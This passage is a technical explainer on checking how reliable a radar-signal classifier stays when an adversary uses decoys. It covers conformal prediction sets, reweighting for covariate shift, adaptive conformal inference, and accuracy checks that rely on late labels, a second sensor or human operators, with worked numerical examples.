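An adversary can use decoys that exactly imitate a missile radar. The classifier is then wrong more often, but its scores stay the same, so average confidence, ATC and agreement all show no change.

### Sets of classes with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction returns a set of classes that contains the true one with a chosen probability 1 − α, such as 90 per cent. A larger set indicates that the classifier is less certain.

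In the simplest version, the team holds back n labelled signals from training and gives each the score −log p(y), which is large when the network gave the true class y a low probability. It sorts these scores from lowest to highest and uses the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold. For a new signal, the set contains every class k whose score −log p(k) is at or below the threshold.

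With 99 held-back signals and α at 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 2.53, which corresponds to a probability of 0.08, a signal with softmax scores of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 gets a set containing the first two classes. If a new signal comes from the same distribution as the 99, its true class's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds even if the network is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, although a poor network produces larger sets.

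Cohen and colleagues tested this on 24 modulations at SNRs of at least 6 decibels. They used 4,800 labelled signals for training and calibration and 1,000 for testing, and repeated the experiment 32 times with a coverage target of 90 per cent. For comparison, they built naive sets by adding classes in descending order of softmax score until the scores totalled 0.9. All the conformal sets met the target, while the naive sets missed it on average and their coverage varied widely between repeats. Holding back half the labelled signals for calibration produced larger sets than rotating the calibration role among 6 or 12 parts of the data. However, rotation requires training 6 or 12 networks, and its proven guarantee is weaker, at a little under 80 per cent.

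Training, calibration and test signals all came from one data set, so the experiment confirms the theorem but does not test it under a distribution shift. The guarantee is also an average over all signals, so it can hold even if the prediction sets always miss the radar mode an adversary would use. For example, if ten modes are equally common, sets that always contain the right class for nine of them and never for the tenth have 90 per cent coverage.

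Abdul-Quddoos, Li and Qian (2026), in *Calibrated RF-Fingerprinting Under Interference With Heterogeneous Transmission Protocols*, tested a related method with an unfamiliar transmitter. Their network identifies the radios active in a recording where several may overlap. They chose its thresholds so that it would miss, on average, at most a share α of the active radios, with α at 0.05, 0.15 or 0.25. The recordings came from six transmitters in an indoor laboratory, and they kept one transmitter out of training and calibration to serve as unfamiliar interference.

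The interference lowered recall by at most 0.04 but precision by as much as 0.22. The guarantee on missed radios therefore nearly held, but the network reported many more radios that weren't there. The team also calibrated separately for each transmitter power setting and each number of active radios, which a receiver in the field would first have to estimate.

### Reweighting for a new mixture

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) extends the guarantee to a changed mixture of signals. It gives each calibration score a weight proportional to

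w(x) = q(x) / p(x),

where q is the density of signals in use and p is their density in the training and calibration data. The threshold then comes from the weighted scores. The same weights can correct an estimate of accuracy. Both uses require P(y | x) to stay the same, so decoys defeat them.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 calibration signals are strong and 100 are weak, but half the signals in use are weak. Each strong signal gets a weight of 0.56 and each weak one a weight of 5. The 100 weak signals now carry half the total weight, which makes the threshold less certain. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) notes this cost and cites a common rule for the effective sample size,

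n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²,

which gives 360 here instead of 1,000. Guarantees can suffer even more than this rule suggests. In an example in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), one small group of inputs is about 21 times as common in use as in training, and some bounds therefore treat the whole calibration set as 21 times smaller.

For a signal that the training data could not contain, p(x) is zero and the ratio is undefined. *KMM-CP* (2026) formally requires the distribution in use to lie within the one that produced the calibration data. In practice, a team would estimate the ratio by training a second classifier to distinguish recorded signals from those met in use. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of each and gives a signal probability c of coming from use, the estimated ratio is c / (1 − c). This is 1 when c is 0.5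 and 99 when c is 0.99. A reserve mode would push c towards 1, where the ratio grows without limit.

No weighting helps with such a mode, because the calibration set contains no signals from it. If the mode makes up 10 per cent of the signals in use, and reweighting restores 90 per cent coverage on the rest, total coverage could be between 81 and 91 per cent.

### Adjusting after every answer

Adaptive conformal inference dispenses with assumptions about the signals altogether. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed α with a level α_t that changes after each answer:

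α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

Here err_t is 1 if the set missed the true class and 0 if it contained it, and γ is the step size. A miss lowers the level, which makes the next set larger, and a success raises it slightly. After T rounds, the share of misses satisfies

|(1/T) Σ_t err_t − α| ≤ (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (Tγ).

With a step of 0.01, a target error of 0.1, an initial level of 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, the right-hand side is 0.91 / 100, or 0.0091. The method therefore misses the true class between 9.1 and 10.9 per cent of the time.

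This holds for every possible sequence, even if an adversary studies the classifier and then picks each signal. When the level drops below 0, the set contains every class and cannot miss, so the level rises. When the level goes above 1, the set is empty and must miss, so the level falls. The level therefore stays within γ of the range from 0 to 1. Since each miss and each success moves the level by a fixed amount, the total number of misses must also stay close to the target.

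The guarantee holds only over the long run. The bound is 9.1 percentage points after 1,000 rounds but 91 points after 100, so it gives no protection in a short engagement. A step of 0.1 would tighten the bound at 1,000 rounds to 1 point, but a single miss would then cut the level from 0.1 to 0.01, and the sets would swing between small and very large.

The method can also meet its coverage target with useless answers. Suppose every signal is hostile and the network gives the true class almost no probability. With the settings above, each miss lowers the level by 0.009, so the level falls below zero after at most 12 misses in a row. From then on the method returns every class about nine times out of ten and misses about once in ten. This meets the 90 per cent target, but a crew would learn nothing from it. Users should therefore track average set size as well as coverage.

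Each update also requires knowing whether the last set contained the true class, but a warning receiver gets no confirmation of a radar's type. Cohen and colleagues had such feedback in a radio test because they predicted received signal strength, which the receiver measured a moment later. Their adaptive intervals approached 90 per cent coverage and were only about 8 per cent wider than the naive ones, which missed the target coverage on both data sets.

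### What confident errors do to each method

In the two-radar example, the network gave a wrong label a score close to 1. To see how such errors affect each estimate, suppose 20 per cent of signals are hostile and the classifier always mislabels them with a score of 0.99. On the other 80 per cent it is calibrated and right 95 per cent of the time, as it was on the team's recordings, so its true overall accuracy is 76 per cent. Suppose also that a second network has learned the same accidental feature and makes the same errors on the hostile signals.

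| Method | Needs labels from use? | Reported | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | No | 96% accuracy | 76% |
| ATC | No | 96% accuracy | 76% |
| Two-network agreement | No | 96% accuracy | 76% |
| Conformal sets, 90% target | No | 90% coverage | 72% |
| Adaptive conformal sets, 90% target | Yes, after every answer | 90% coverage | About 90% |
| Labels for a random sample | Yes, for the sample | About 76% accuracy | 76% |

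All the methods that need no labels collected during use fail, and three of them show reliability improving slightly. Reweighting would not fix the conformal sets if the recordings contained no hostile signals. The adaptive method meets its guarantee, but only by returning every class for about half of all signals, including familiar ones, because it can't tell which signals are hostile.

The attacks by Krunz and colleagues support the harsh assumption about the second network, because they worked almost as well when the attacker didn't know the random starting weights. Networks that differ only in those weights evidently share many weaknesses. Training the second network on different inputs, such as pulse timing instead of I/Q samples, should make shared errors less likely. An out-of-distribution score could also flag the hostile signals, unless the adversary has designed them to pass it.

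### Late labels, other sensors and operators

Labels that arrive late can still correct an estimate of accuracy. If analysts establish the true class of 400 signals drawn at random from last month's, they can estimate that month's accuracy with a standard error of about 2 percentage points, whatever the adversary sent. The draw has to be random because analysts who checked only low-scoring signals would find none of the confident errors in the example. Some signals also tend to be easier to label than others, since a radar that guided a missile leaves more evidence than one that only searched. If analysts can't label part of the sample, they should report how large that part is, because the accuracy on it could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

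Late labels weaken the adaptive method's guarantee. If each label arrives d rounds late, the classifier can make up to d further misses before the first miss has any effect. By the same reasoning as in the original proof, this adds d / T to the bound, where T is the number of rounds. With 10,000 rounds and labels 1,000 rounds late, the bound rises from 0.9 to 10.9 percentage points.

Another sensor can provide a check within seconds. Suppose a camera separates two kinds of vehicle correctly with a known probability b, the radar classifier does so with an unknown probability a, and their errors are independent. They agree with probability

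g = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), so a = (g + b − 1) / (2b − 1).

If the second sensor's accuracy, b, is 0.95 and it agrees with the classifier on 73.4 per cent of vehicles, the classifier's accuracy is 76 per cent. The calculation doesn't use the classifier's scores, so confident errors can't distort it. With three sensors whose errors are independent, the team can work out all three accuracies from the three rates of agreement without knowing b, as long as each sensor is right more than half the time.

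The method's weak point is its assumption that the two sensors make independent errors. If a decoy vehicle carrying a false transmitter also fools the camera, and the camera repeats the classifier's mistakes on the hostile 20 per cent, the two agree on 92.4 per cent of vehicles and the formula gives an accuracy of 97 per cent. The second sensor should therefore measure something that is hard to fake at the same time as the signal, such as the vehicle's movement over several hours.

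Operators can check answers too, but they also make errors, especially when targets are rare. In a field experiment in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people missed significantly more targets when 20 per cent of the items were targets than when 50 per cent were. Networks trained on their labels showed much the same pattern. An unrecorded radar mode would usually make up far less than 20 per cent of signals. A team could add recordings of known hostile signals to the operators' queue, which would make targets less rare and let the team measure how many the operators miss. Suppose the operators catch 70 of 100 added recordings and find 14 errors in a random sample of real signals. If the real errors are no harder to spot than the added recordings, the sample probably contains about 20 errors.
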